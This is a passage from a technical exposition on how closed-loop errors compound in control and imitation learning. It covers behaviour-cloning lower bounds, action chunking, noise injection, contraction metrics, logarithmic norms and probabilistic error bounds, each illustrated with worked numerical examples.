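Certificates centred on nominal states raise a related problem. Wendl and colleagues, for example, compute a box of observations around each state of a simulated run. If such a box is large enough to contain both the sensor error and the state deviation, it limits how far the action taken can be from the nominal run's action at that step. The triangle inequality then gives

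$$e_{t+1} \le L_x e_t + L_a\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now limits the distance between actions taken in two different states. The constant $L_x$ belongs to the dynamics alone, and in the toy example it is 1.5 even under the firm policy. This bound is valid but ignores the benefit of feedback. It treats every correction that the policy makes in response to the deviation as another error.

### Learning from the expert's own states

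Imitation learning is the most common case in which the action error is measured only at nominal states. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of the states and actions while the expert controls the system. The error on held-out recordings is measured at states on the expert's trajectory, so the perturbed-loop bound applies. Its constant $\hat L$ depends on the dynamics, which the learner usually does not know.

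Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the network after each small random batch of examples, so the policy changes slightly with each update. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that these changes barely affected the imitation error but made the reward over long runs oscillate sharply. They traced the oscillations to unstable closed loops, which amplified the small differences between successive policies. Several standard remedies did not help, but averaging the network's weights over recent updates was surprisingly effective.

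The table in the previous section suggests how this can happen. Two successive versions of a policy could have the same action error of 0.01 on the expert's states while their closed loops have constants of 0.95 and 1.05. After 100 steps, the bounds on their deviations are 0.2 and 26.

One might expect the problem to disappear if the system is stable to begin with. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that it does not. They use a demanding notion of stability, called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take any two starting states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and any two sequences of actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

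$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u_k'\| .$$

The effect of each past action difference therefore decays exponentially. If the actions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, these differences contribute at most $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ in total. The same definition applies to a closed loop if $u_k$ and $u_k'$ are disturbances added to the policy's actions. The toy robot under its firm policy satisfies the definition with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The toy robot is unstable without feedback, but in the harder examples below the system is stable both with the expert and without control.

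If the learned loop is stable in this sense, imitation works well. The authors measure the training error as the average distance between the learner's and the expert's actions on the expert's states, added up over the run. The execution error is the difference in expected total cost when each policy controls the system, where the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They prove that the execution error is at most

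$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L_{\hat\pi})$$

times the training error, where $L_{\hat\pi}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $L_{\hat\pi} = 1$, the factor is 6, whether the run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. As in the perturbed-loop bound, the constants $C$ and $\rho$ describe the loop with the learned policy in it.

### Two systems that look the same

Knowing that the expert's loop is stable does not show that the learner's loop is. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with two systems that produce identical recordings but need different corrections. The state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the actions $u_p$ and $u_q$ are added to them. For one choice of their parameter, system 1 follows

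$$p' = 1.25p + 0.375q + u_p, \qquad q' = -0.375p + 0.5q + u_q,$$

and system 2 follows

$$p' = -0.9375p + 0.375q + u_p, \qquad q' = 0.5q + u_q,$$

where the prime marks the next state. Each system settles at zero if left alone. Each also has its own expert, which brings $p$ to zero in one step while $q$ halves at every step.

Suppose all recordings start with $p = 0$. Then $p$ stays at zero, $q$ halves, and both experts choose $u_p = -0.375q$ and $u_q = 0$. The recordings are identical, so no amount of such data is enough to identify which system the learner is controlling.

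The learner can copy the response to $q$ perfectly, but it also needs some response to $p$. Suppose it uses $u_p = ap - 0.375q$. A small error in $p$ is then multiplied by $1.25 + a$ per step in system 1 and by $a - 0.9375$ in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is below $-0.25$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is above $-0.0625$, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. The best compromise still lets the error grow by about 9 percent per step in at least one system. If the learner picks the other system's expert, the error more than doubles at every step.

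Both systems would have been stable with no action. In system 1, a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and the lower $q$ then pulls $p$ back. The expert's action cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$, so a learner that copies it also removes this correction. The expert responds directly to $p$ instead, but the recordings contain no example of that response.

### How fast the execution error can grow

The linear example alone produces no initial error in $p$, because the learner can copy a linear policy exactly. The full construction therefore adds a second group of starting states in a separate region, where the expert must cancel an unknown curved function that the learner can only approximate from a finite number of recordings. After one step the expert is at zero, while the learner is slightly off in the $p$ direction. The learner's loop may then amplify the difference.

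The resulting theorem concerns *simple* policies, which have no memory, respond smoothly to the state, and may add random noise only if its distribution is the same in every state. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the accuracy that a good learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ recordings, up to a constant. For every method that returns simple policies, at least one system in the family gives an execution error of at least a constant times

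$$\min\left\{1.05^H\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L_{\hat\pi}^2}\right\},$$

where $M$ limits the curvature of the learned policy. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The error stops growing at the cap, which is lower for policies that may respond more steeply or bend more sharply. All the systems and experts in the family are stable, smooth and Lipschitz.

This is a worst-case result, and an individual robot may behave much better. But it applies however the learner uses the recordings, as long as the learner produces a simple policy and has no other interaction with the system or the expert. Better optimisation, a different loss or offline reinforcement learning therefore cannot avoid it. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system, although finding one might require a lot of computation.

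Simchowitz and colleagues tested a four-dimensional version of the construction. They trained on 8,192 recorded trajectories and ran the learned policies for up to 32 steps. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the deviation in actual runs rose, so selecting a policy by its held-out error would have favored policies that deviated more. Random actions did better than all the learned policies. They caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate because the system was stable without control.

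More complex policies can escape the construction. In a simplified version, the state follows $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$, where $\rho$ is a known number above 1 and $\xi$ is either 1 or $-1$, but the learner does not know which. No smooth, memoryless, deterministic policy works for both signs. Alternating between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = \rho x$ works because, for either sign, one of the two actions brings the state exactly to zero. With $\rho = 1.2$, a wrong guess increases an initial deviation of 0.01 to 0.024, and the next action removes it.

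Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time. After ten steps, the chance that every guess was wrong is about one in a thousand, but when that happens the deviation has grown about 6,300-fold. For a broad class of policies whose randomness depends on the state, the authors prove a weaker lower bound, in which the large deviations occur in rare runs. In their simulation, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning.

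If the dynamics may be unstable without control, even such policies do not help. There is a family of systems in which the expert still stabilises every system, but any learner has an execution error of at least a constant times $2^H\epsilon_n$ on one of them, up to a constant cap. This holds even for policies with memory, sharp jumps and any kind of randomness. The number of dimensions the construction needs grows only logarithmically with the horizon, and 43 are enough for 100 steps.

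### Why discrete actions are easier

These exponential results seem to contradict a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who bounded the cost of imitation by a polynomial in the horizon without assuming that the system is stable. They count the steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. The two runs are identical until the first such step, and from then on each remaining step can add at most one unit of cost.

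For example, suppose a program copies a chess player for 100 moves and chooses a different move with probability 0.001 in each position the player reaches. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1. Each can add at most 100 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. In general, a mistake probability of $p$ per step over $H$ steps adds at most $pH^2$ to the expected cost. This bound holds however strongly the system amplifies a deviation, because it already includes the maximum cost at every step after the first mistake.

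With continuous actions, the learner almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem, learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can reach an average error of about $1/n$. But in the worst case its prediction differs from the true value with probability 1, however large $n$ is, so every step counts as a mistake. Setting $p = 1$ then gives an upper limit of $H^2$, which is useless because the cost can never exceed $H$.

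More recent work by Foster and colleagues on imitation with discrete actions removes the dependence on the horizon in some cases by training with a logarithmic loss. It too requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly with high probability, so it has the same limitation when a deterministic expert chooses continuous actions. If the actions are rounded to a grid, the learner can match the rounded actions exactly, but the rounding is itself an action error, and the closed loop can amplify it like any other.

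### Collecting data around the expert's path

The nominal-loop bound becomes usable again if the action error is small throughout a neighbourhood of the expert's trajectory. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough. At every step after the first, their distribution must have a density that changes gradually in all directions, except near an edge where the state rarely lies. The learned and expert policies must be smooth and bounded, and the training error must be small enough. The expert's loop must be stable, but the system may be unstable without control.

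Under these conditions the execution error is at most a constant times

$$H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\,\big(\text{training error} + \sqrt{q}\,\big),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the expert's state lies near the edge of the well-covered region. The constant depends on the dimension and on how smooth the policies are. The bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, and $C$ and $\rho$ now describe the expert's loop.

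The proof first shows that if the action error is small on average, it is also small close to a typical expert state, because the data are spread out and the policies are smooth. It then uses an induction like the one for certificates. If the action error is at most $(1-\rho)r/C$ everywhere within distance $r$ of the expert's trajectory, stability keeps the learner within $r$, where the limit on the error still holds. The recordings in the two-system example do not meet the density condition, since they all lie on the line $p = 0$.

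Experts that perform a task well tend to produce data with little variation, so someone has to add it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses a simple method. While the expert controls the system, a computer adds random noise to each action before the system executes it, but records the action the expert intended. In the two-system example, the noise would push $p$ away from zero, and the expert's next action would show the missing response.

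The noise passes through the same closed loop as the learner's later errors, so it tends to spread the states most in the directions in which the loop is most sensitive. The method needs a stable expert loop and smooth dynamics and policies, but the system itself need not be stable, and the expert need not be queried repeatedly.

Part of the data should still come without noise. When the policy is curved, noise can hide details of how the expert behaves on its normal path. The paper constructs two policies that a learner could tell apart from a single clean recording, but almost certainly could not from noisy recordings if the actions have many dimensions and there are not too many recordings. Even if the learner fits the noisy data perfectly, its error is at least of order $\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise.

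In tests on HalfCheetah, injecting large enough noise improved performance about as much as methods that collect data in several rounds, such as DAgger, which asks the expert for the correct action in the states the learner reaches. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection improved performance reliably, while the multi-round methods sometimes did worse. Noise injection requires the expert to operate the system with deliberately wrong actions, which is more acceptable in a simulator than on a road.

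### Executing several actions without looking

If the system is stable without control, the learner can avoid the lower bound with ordinary recordings by using *action chunking*. The policy observes the state once, predicts the next $\ell$ actions, and executes them all before observing again. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to deviations and so cannot amplify them. The dynamics alone determine how existing deviations change, and in a stable system they shrink.

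The system $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ returns to zero without control, but the badly learned policy $\hat\pi(x) = 0.2x$ pushes it away from zero. If the policy observes the state at every step, the loop has constant 1.1 and deviations grow. The learner might instead execute a chunk of planned actions without observing the state again, using a wrong internal model in which the state halves at every step under this policy. From a state of 1, it plans the actions 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The true states are 1.1, 1.09, 1.03 and 0.95, so the deviation has shrunk slightly after four steps. A chunk of eight actions reduces it to 0.64.

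*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves the general result, assuming that the true system is stable without control, the policies are Lipschitz, and the learned policy stabilises the learner's own model, even if that model is very different from the true system. If the chunks are long enough, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the policy's Lipschitz constant and $C$. It also increases as $\rho$ approaches 1, because deviations then take longer to shrink.

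The policy must execute the actions it predicts. If it predicts eight actions but executes only one before observing again, it still reacts at every step, and the lower bound still applies. On a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The policies in this test saw the full state, so the improvement did not come merely from making up for missing information. Chunking also avoided the exponential growth in the four-dimensional test by Simchowitz and colleagues.

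Chunking would be a poor choice for the toy robot. Its dynamics multiply a lean by 1.5 at every step, so a lean of 0.1 degrees at the start of a four-step chunk grows to about 0.5 degrees before the policy can respond. Robot arms are often better suited to chunking because the learned policy only chooses target positions. A fast low-level controller moves the arm towards each target, and the arm and controller together form a stable system even while the policy receives no new observations.

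### Matching how the expert's actions change

Another approach is to get more information out of the same recordings. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which also matches how fast the expert's actions change, does this along the recorded path. For a deterministic policy, the training loss is

$$\|\hat\pi(x) - u\|^2 + \|\nabla\hat\pi(x)\,\dot x - \dot u\|^2,$$

where $\dot x$ and $\dot u$ are the changes in the expert's state and action from one recorded step to the next, and $\nabla\hat\pi$ is the derivative of the learned policy. They prove that the action error at time $t$ on the expert's trajectory is at most the initial error plus $t$ times the largest mismatch in the rate of change. This can reduce the action error in their bound on the state deviation.

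It does not necessarily reduce the growth rate $\beta$, which contains $L_e$. This constant limits how fast the two policies can move apart in any direction, including sideways from the expert's path, while the loss compares them only along the path. In the two-system example, the recordings move along the line $p = 0$, so a learner could match every change in the expert's actions and still have no information about the response to $p$. The lower bound for simple policies still applies. TaSIL, a 2022 method, matches the expert's derivatives more fully, but Cheng and colleagues consider it too complicated for most practical uses.

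The path-based method nevertheless helped a lot on standard benchmarks when data were scarce. With 10,000 recorded steps from an expert, it raised the score of ordinary behaviour cloning from 26.7 to 91.1 on a simulated two-legged walker and from 21.5 to 67.3 on a one-legged hopper. A score of about 100 matches the expert. On HalfCheetah the score rose only from 2.4 to 5.7. With the full datasets of up to about two million steps, the gains were mostly small.

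Cheng and colleagues also compared derivative matching with LipsNet, a network design that limits the policy's own Lipschitz constant. They added each method to the same reinforcement learning algorithm and tested it on nine tasks with little data. LipsNet left the average score at 14.7, while derivative matching raised it to 45.8. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor result to LipsNet's limited ability to fit the data. A smaller $L_{\hat\pi}$ also does not guarantee a smaller $\hat L$, as the toy robot's weak and firm policies show.

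## Why the bound can be far too large, even for linear systems

Even with the correct Lipschitz constant and action error, a Grönwall bound can exceed the actual deviation by a factor of a million. No smaller factor follows from $L$, $L_a$, $\varepsilon$ and $H$ alone, but these four numbers omit other properties of the system that affect the deviation. Linear systems show this best because their true worst-case deviation is easy to compute and compare with the bound.

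### Adding constants ignores feedback

For the system $x' = 1.2x + u$ with the policy $u = -0.7x$, the closed-loop map is $F(x) = 0.5x$, so $L = 0.5$. An engineer who knows only the separate constants $L_x = 1.2$, $L_a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.7$ must use $L_x + L_a L_\pi = 1.9$ instead. Over 20 steps, the amplification factor is 2 with the true constant and about 418,000 with the sum.

The sum also ranks controllers backwards. It is smallest when $L_\pi = 0$, meaning that the policy ignores the state. Under such a policy, the system keeps its own growth factor of 1.2 per step, and the amplification factor over 20 steps is 187. For the controller that stabilises the system, the sum gives an amplification factor more than two thousand times larger. Since the sum can never fall below $L_x$, it cannot certify any controller for a system that is unstable on its own.

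Several of the earlier growth rates contain this sum, which is convenient because the constants of the simulator and the policy can come from different people. To avoid the loss, an engineer has to bound the slope of the composed map, $\partial f/\partial x + (\partial f/\partial u)(\partial \pi/\partial x)$, so that opposite signs can cancel before anyone takes a norm. (For a neural network policy, estimating $L_\pi$ adds further slack of its own.)

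The sum is exact when the policy pushes the same way as the dynamics. With $u = +0.7x$, the closed-loop map really is $1.9x$.

### A product of norms exceeds the norm of the product

Suppose the engineer has the closed-loop map exactly, and it is the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.075 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate can be read as a position error and the second as a speed. The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the norm of its matrix, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the Euclidean norm this constant is 1.42, so the bound is calculated as if the loop were strongly expanding.

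But deviations in this loop die out. The *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, determines how fast they shrink in the long run, and it is 0.74 here. As $k$ grows, $\|A^k\|^{1/k}$ approaches the spectral radius for any matrix norm.

The bound is too large because it allows for every step stretching the deviation by a factor of 1.42. The deviation that stretches most in one step points in a different direction afterward, so the next step stretches it less. For example, a position error of 1 with no speed becomes $(0.95, -1)$ after one step. Its Euclidean size rises to 1.38, although the new speed will bring the position back. The size peaks at about 1.7 after three steps and is below 1 from the seventh step onward.

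An error made $k$ steps before the end contributes at most $\|A^k\|$ times its original size, so the total is at most the largest single error times the sum of the norms of all powers, which is 12.4. Errors that all push the final speed the same way reach a factor of 11.5, so 12.4 is close to the true worst case if errors can push the state in any direction. The amplification factor for $L = 1.42$ and 50 steps is about $9 \times 10^7$, roughly seven million times larger than 12.4.

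A *weighted norm* repairs most of this. Measure a deviation with position $p$ and speed $v$ by

$$\|(p,v)\|_P = \sqrt{p^2 + 0.45\,pv + 0.075\,v^2}.$$

Under this measure, a deviation is smaller when its speed carries the position back towards zero. The starting deviation $(1, 0)$ has squared size 1, and the next deviation, $(0.95, -1)$, has squared size $0.9025 - 0.4275 + 0.075 = 0.55$. Every step multiplies the squared size of every deviation by exactly 0.55. The Lipschitz constant in this norm is therefore $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$, equal to the spectral radius, and the amplification factor never exceeds $1/(1 - \sqrt{0.55}) \approx 3.9$.

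The safe set and the action errors are still measured in the ordinary norm, so the bound has to include the conversion into the weighted norm and back. The weights form a matrix $P$ whose largest eigenvalue is 45 times its smallest. This ratio is the *condition number*, and the conversion enlarges the bound by at most its square root, 6.7. The final factor is therefore 26, about twice the true worst case, for any number of steps.

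One can also keep the Euclidean norm and bound several steps at once. Ten steps of this loop shrink every deviation to at most 0.29 of its size. Adding the norms of $A^0$ to $A^9$ and dividing by $1 - 0.29$ gives 16.4, again for any horizon. But for a nonlinear loop, this requires a Lipschitz constant for the ten-step map, which may be hard to find.

The choice of norm can matter even when nothing grows. A rotation by 45 degrees preserves Euclidean distances, so $L = 1$ in the Euclidean norm. In the max norm, the same rotation has $L = \sqrt 2$, because the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the rotated box is larger than the original. After 50 steps, the product of the max norms is about 34 million. Numerical analysts call this effect wrapping. Neumaier (1993), in *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*, credits Ramon Moore, a founder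 of interval arithmetic, with noticing that it ruins naive enclosures even on simple problems. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) accordingly leaves the norms for states and inputs open, so the user can choose the pair that gives the tightest reachable set.

### One set of weights for the whole loop

A nonlinear loop can amplify errors even if the spectral radius of its derivative is below 1 at every state. Suppose the loop alternates between two linear maps, one with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, the other with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Each has spectral radius zero, and applying either of them twice gives zero. But alternating them takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, then to $(0, 4)$, doubling the vector's length at every step. In this case, the product of the maps' Euclidean norms equals the growth factor exactly.

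What works is a single measure of distance in which deviations shrink at every state. It can be one fixed matrix of weights or a matrix $M(x,t)$ that varies smoothly with state and time, provided the condition accounts for that variation. Contraction theory studies such measures. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, set the two kinds of bound side by side for a learned controller in continuous time. They split the error into a part of at most $\epsilon_0$ that is always present and a part of at most $\epsilon_1$ times the deviation. Let $d$ limit any outside disturbance, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the slope function. With no initial deviation, the Grönwall bound is

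$$e(t) \le \frac{\epsilon_0 + d}{K + \epsilon_1}\left(\mathrm{e}^{(K + \epsilon_1)t} - 1\right).$$

If the intended loop contracts at rate $\alpha$ in a metric whose weights have condition number $\chi$, then

$$e(t) \le \frac{\epsilon_0 + d}{\alpha - \epsilon_1\sqrt\chi}\,\sqrt\chi,$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Suppose $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, $\sqrt\chi = 6.7$, $\epsilon_0 + d = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0$. After ten seconds the first bound is 36 billion. The second is 0.067 and stays there.

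In the second formula, the condition number multiplies the size of the tube around the intended path and also limits how fast the learned policy may depart from the intended one as the state moves away. In the example, a rate of $\epsilon_1 = 0.15$ is already too high. This rate depended on $L_e$ in the comparison between expert and learner, so a small error on the expert's path doesn't guarantee that it is small enough.

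A good metric therefore has a small condition number. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a convex optimisation that searches for the metric with the smallest long-run error bound. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) trains a controller and a metric together as neural networks and penalises large condition numbers, since they affect how far the tracking error can overshoot. Training on the contraction condition alone gave poor results, so the method adds two more losses to guide the metric.

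None of this is needed for *normal* matrices, which include symmetric matrices and scaled rotations. Their Euclidean norm equals their spectral radius, so the amplification factor is exactly the sum of the norms of the matrix's powers.

### A Lipschitz constant carries no sign

In continuous time, more information can disappear before the first step. Consider a motor whose inner control loop removes a speed error at a rate of 100 per second, so that $\dot x = -100x$, plus a disturbance of size at most $b$. The slope function $-100x$ has Lipschitz constant 100, and so does $+100x$. A bound that uses only this constant has to allow for the second system, in which errors explode. After one second it gives

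$$b\,\frac{\mathrm{e}^{100} - 1}{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{41}\, b,$$

while the real deviation never exceeds $b/100$.

Germund Dahlquist dealt with this problem in 1958. Söderlind (2006), in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, explains that Dahlquist wanted error bounds that distinguish between running a differential equation forwards and backwards in time. Reversing time turns $-100x$ into $+100x$. Dahlquist's *logarithmic norm*, which Sergei Lozinskii introduced independently in the same year, is

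$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

Here $I + hA$ is the effect of a very short step of length $h$. For the motor, $\|I + hA\| = 1 - 100h$ once $h$ is small enough, so $\mu = -100$. The ordinary norm discards the minus sign because it measures $A$ alone. The logarithmic norm keeps it because it measures how $A$ changes a deviation that already exists. (It is not really a norm, since norms cannot be negative.)

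*What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) proves that deviations in a linear system shrink or grow at most like $\mathrm{e}^{\mu(A)t}$, and that no smaller rate works for all times. The proof establishes the bound on a short interval, with an arbitrarily small allowance, then divides any longer time into equal short intervals and raises the short-time bound to the matching power. *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (2007) uses the triangle inequality to show that $-\|A\| \le \mu(A) \le \|A\|$, so the logarithmic norm never gives a worse bound than the Lipschitz constant $\|A\|$.

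It is also easy to compute. In the max norm, it is the largest row total, where each total is the diagonal entry with its sign plus the absolute values of the other entries. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest eigenvalue of $(A + A^\top)/2$ for a real matrix. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* gives the example of a six-by-six matrix whose diagonal runs from $-5$ to $-15$. Its logarithmic norm is $-3$ in the max norm and $-4.24$ in the Euclidean norm, and its slowest mode decays at a rate of 4.55. The matrix's ordinary max norm is 19.2. For a steady disturbance of size 1, a bound with rate 19.2 allows a deviation of 11 million after one time unit, while a bound with rate $-3$ allows 0.32.

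For a nonlinear slope function $g$, the counterpart is the one-sided Lipschitz constant, the smallest $\mu$ with

$$(x - y)\cdot\big(g(x) - g(y)\big) \le \mu\,\|x - y\|^2$$

for all pairs of states. For $g(x) = -x^3$ this constant is 0, although $g$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line.

Neumaier uses the one-sided constant to prove a version of the contracting bound from the earlier derivation. If the integral of the rate $\mu$ over each step is at most a negative number $\kappa$, and each step adds an error of at most $r$, then the deviation never exceeds the larger of the initial deviation and $r/(1 - \mathrm{e}^\kappa)$. The motor with steps of 0.05 seconds has $\kappa = -5$, so old errors add less than one percent to the latest one. The rate can be positive for part of a step, as long as its integral over the whole step is at most $\kappa$.

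Computing $L$ from the slope function can lose the sign in a discrete loop too. With one-millisecond steps, the motor's error shrinks to about 0.9 of its size at each step, but the usual $1 + hK$ gives 1.1. *Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014) shows the same problem with $\dot x = -x$, where the ordinary estimate of the stretch over a time step is never below 1. A proof that all solutions converge to one another needs an estimate below 1, which the paper gets from the logarithmic norm.

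### An absolute value in a medical safety proof

Dropping the sign of the rate is sometimes deliberate. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* replaces the rate $\lambda$ by $|\lambda|$ in its safety theorem, which needs a margin that keeps a patient safe between two clinical interactions. The paper describes this choice as conservative when $\lambda$ is negative, but makes it so that one formula covers both stable and unstable patients.

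The paper also contains a lemma that keeps the sign of $\lambda$, but it is false for negative $\lambda$, so it should not simply replace the theorem's version. Besides a steady drift $b$, the lemma allows a disturbance that varies over time, and it multiplies the total disturbance so far by $\mathrm{e}^{\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time since the last interaction. With $\lambda = -1$ and $\tau = 5$, this factor is 0.007. But a short shock just before the end has had no time to decay, so its factor should be nearly 1. The absolute value makes the final theorem valid, but it raises the factor to $\mathrm{e}^5$, or about 148.

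A better fix for stable patients keeps the sign of $\lambda$ in the drift term, $b(\mathrm{e}^{\lambda\tau} - 1)/\lambda$, and multiplies the total disturbance by 1. The issue doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which use a constant safety margin instead of the formula.

Keeping the sign doesn't improve the bound when the system pushes deviations apart at the full rate, as $\dot x = +100x$ does. In the max norm, $\mu(A) = \|A\|$ for every matrix without negative entries. The logarithmic norm also depends on the choice of norm. The system $\dot x = -x + 10y$, $\dot y = -y$ is stable, but its Euclidean logarithmic norm is $+4$, because $y$ can make $x$ grow for a while before both decay. Measuring $y$ in units ten times smaller lowers the value to $-0.5$, but converting the bound back to the original units can multiply it by up to 10.

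### Errors need not line up

To reach the bound, every action error has to push the state in the direction that hurts most. Random errors partly cancel. Suppose that the effect of each error on the next state has average zero, whatever happened before, and a root-mean-square size of $s$. (The root mean square is the square root of the average square.) In the Euclidean norm, the squared deviation after a step is the squared size of the old deviation after passing through the loop, plus the squared size of the new error, plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

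$$\mathbb{E}\,e_{t+1}^2 \le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\,e_t^2 + s^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. Unrolling this from $e_0 = 0$ as before gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,e_H^2} \le s\,\sqrt{\frac{L^{2H} - 1}{L^2 - 1}}.$$

At $L = 1$ the root becomes $\sqrt H$, so a typical deviation after 100 steps is 10 times one error instead of 100 times. For a single state variable and errors of exactly 0.01, the table compares the deviation when all errors have the same sign with the deviation when a fair coin toss decides each sign.

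| $L$ | 100 steps, one direction | 100 steps, random signs (root mean square) | 200 steps, one direction | 200 steps, random signs (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 1.05 | 26 | 4.1 | 3,460 | 540 |

The ratio between the columns keeps growing with the horizon only for the neutral loop. For the other two, it settles near $\sqrt{(1 + L)/|1 - L|}$, which is a little over 6. With $L = 1.5$ it is only 2.2. In an expanding loop, the first few errors dominate the result, so random signs cancel little of it and the deviation still grows exponentially.

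Rounding errors in long sums are the best-studied case with $L$ close to 1. Each computer operation has a relative error of at most $u$, and the classical error bound for a sum of $n$ products grows like $nu$. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives bounds that grow like $\sqrt n\,u$, confirming an old intuition of the numerical analyst James Wilkinson. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which develops error limits for tests of low-precision GPU code, reports that square-root growth matches observed errors far better than linear growth. Later versions of the theory don't require the errors to be independent, as long as each error averages zero given the earlier ones. This weaker condition matters in a control loop, where each error depends on the state and hence on all previous errors.

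*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* uses Azuma's inequality, which limits how often a sum of bounded zero-mean terms can be large. For the loop with $L = 0.95$, this inequality shows that the deviation at step 100 is below 0.125 with probability 99.9 percent, while the worst-case bound is 0.2. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove mean-square bounds for contracting nonlinear systems with white noise and convert them into probabilities with Markov's inequality, which uses much less information. For the same loop, that conversion gives a bound of 1.01 at 99.9 percent, about five times the worst-case bound.

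*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) gives a sharper high-probability bound on the gap between a noisy trajectory and its noise-free version, and shows with linear examples that nobody can improve it without further assumptions. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* uses a worst-case Lipschitz reachable set for the noise-free system to build a set that contains the noisy state with a chosen probability. This approach seems sensible because it keeps the worst-case bound for inputs that someone might choose badly and uses the smaller probabilistic bound only for random noise.

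The weakest assumption is that the errors average to zero. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) warns that this may fail even for rounding errors. Suppose errors of size 0.01 have an average of 0.001 in one direction. At $L = 1$, this bias contributes 0.1 after 100 steps, as much as the random part. After 10,000 steps, the bias contributes 10 and the random part contributes 1.

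Action errors in control often persist or repeat instead of averaging out. A camera that has drifted to the left stays there, and a neural network makes the same mistake each time the robot returns to the same state. An adversary who observes the state can choose every error to push the same way, so the full bound applies again. A per-step certificate limits the size of each error but not their average, so it doesn't justify using the square root.

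### The worst state and the states a run visits

The constant $L$ is the largest stretch anywhere in the region, even if the run passes through that spot once or never. The *Lyapunov exponent* replaces it with an average along the run. Let $J_t$ be the derivative of $F$ at the state $x_t$, the matrix that maps a tiny deviation at step $t$ to the next one. The largest exponent is

$$\Lambda = \lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\,\log\,\|J_{H-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\|,$$

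or the upper limit if the sequence does not settle. It is the long-run exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. Since the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and each norm is at most $L$,

$$\Lambda \le \limsup_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\|J_t\| \le \log L.$$

The first inequality ignores changes of direction, which is why the matrix $A$ looked unstable. For that matrix, $\Lambda = \log 0.74 = -0.30$, whereas $\log L = 0.35$. The second inequality ignores the difference between the average state and the worst one.

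The map $F(x) = 4x(1 - x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the second loss on its own, because with a single state variable there are no directions to change. Its slope is $4 - 8x$, which has magnitude 4 at both ends and is zero in the middle. So $L = 4$, but for almost every starting point the exponent is $\log 2$. If two runs start a millionth apart, the bound exceeds 1 at step 10, while growth at the average rate would take until step 20. Growth at the average rate is still chaotic, so this loop becomes unpredictable over long horizons, but more slowly than the bound suggests.

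The two rates agree when a run stays where the stretch is largest. For example, a run of this map that starts exactly at 0 stays there, and small deviations from it grow fourfold per step.

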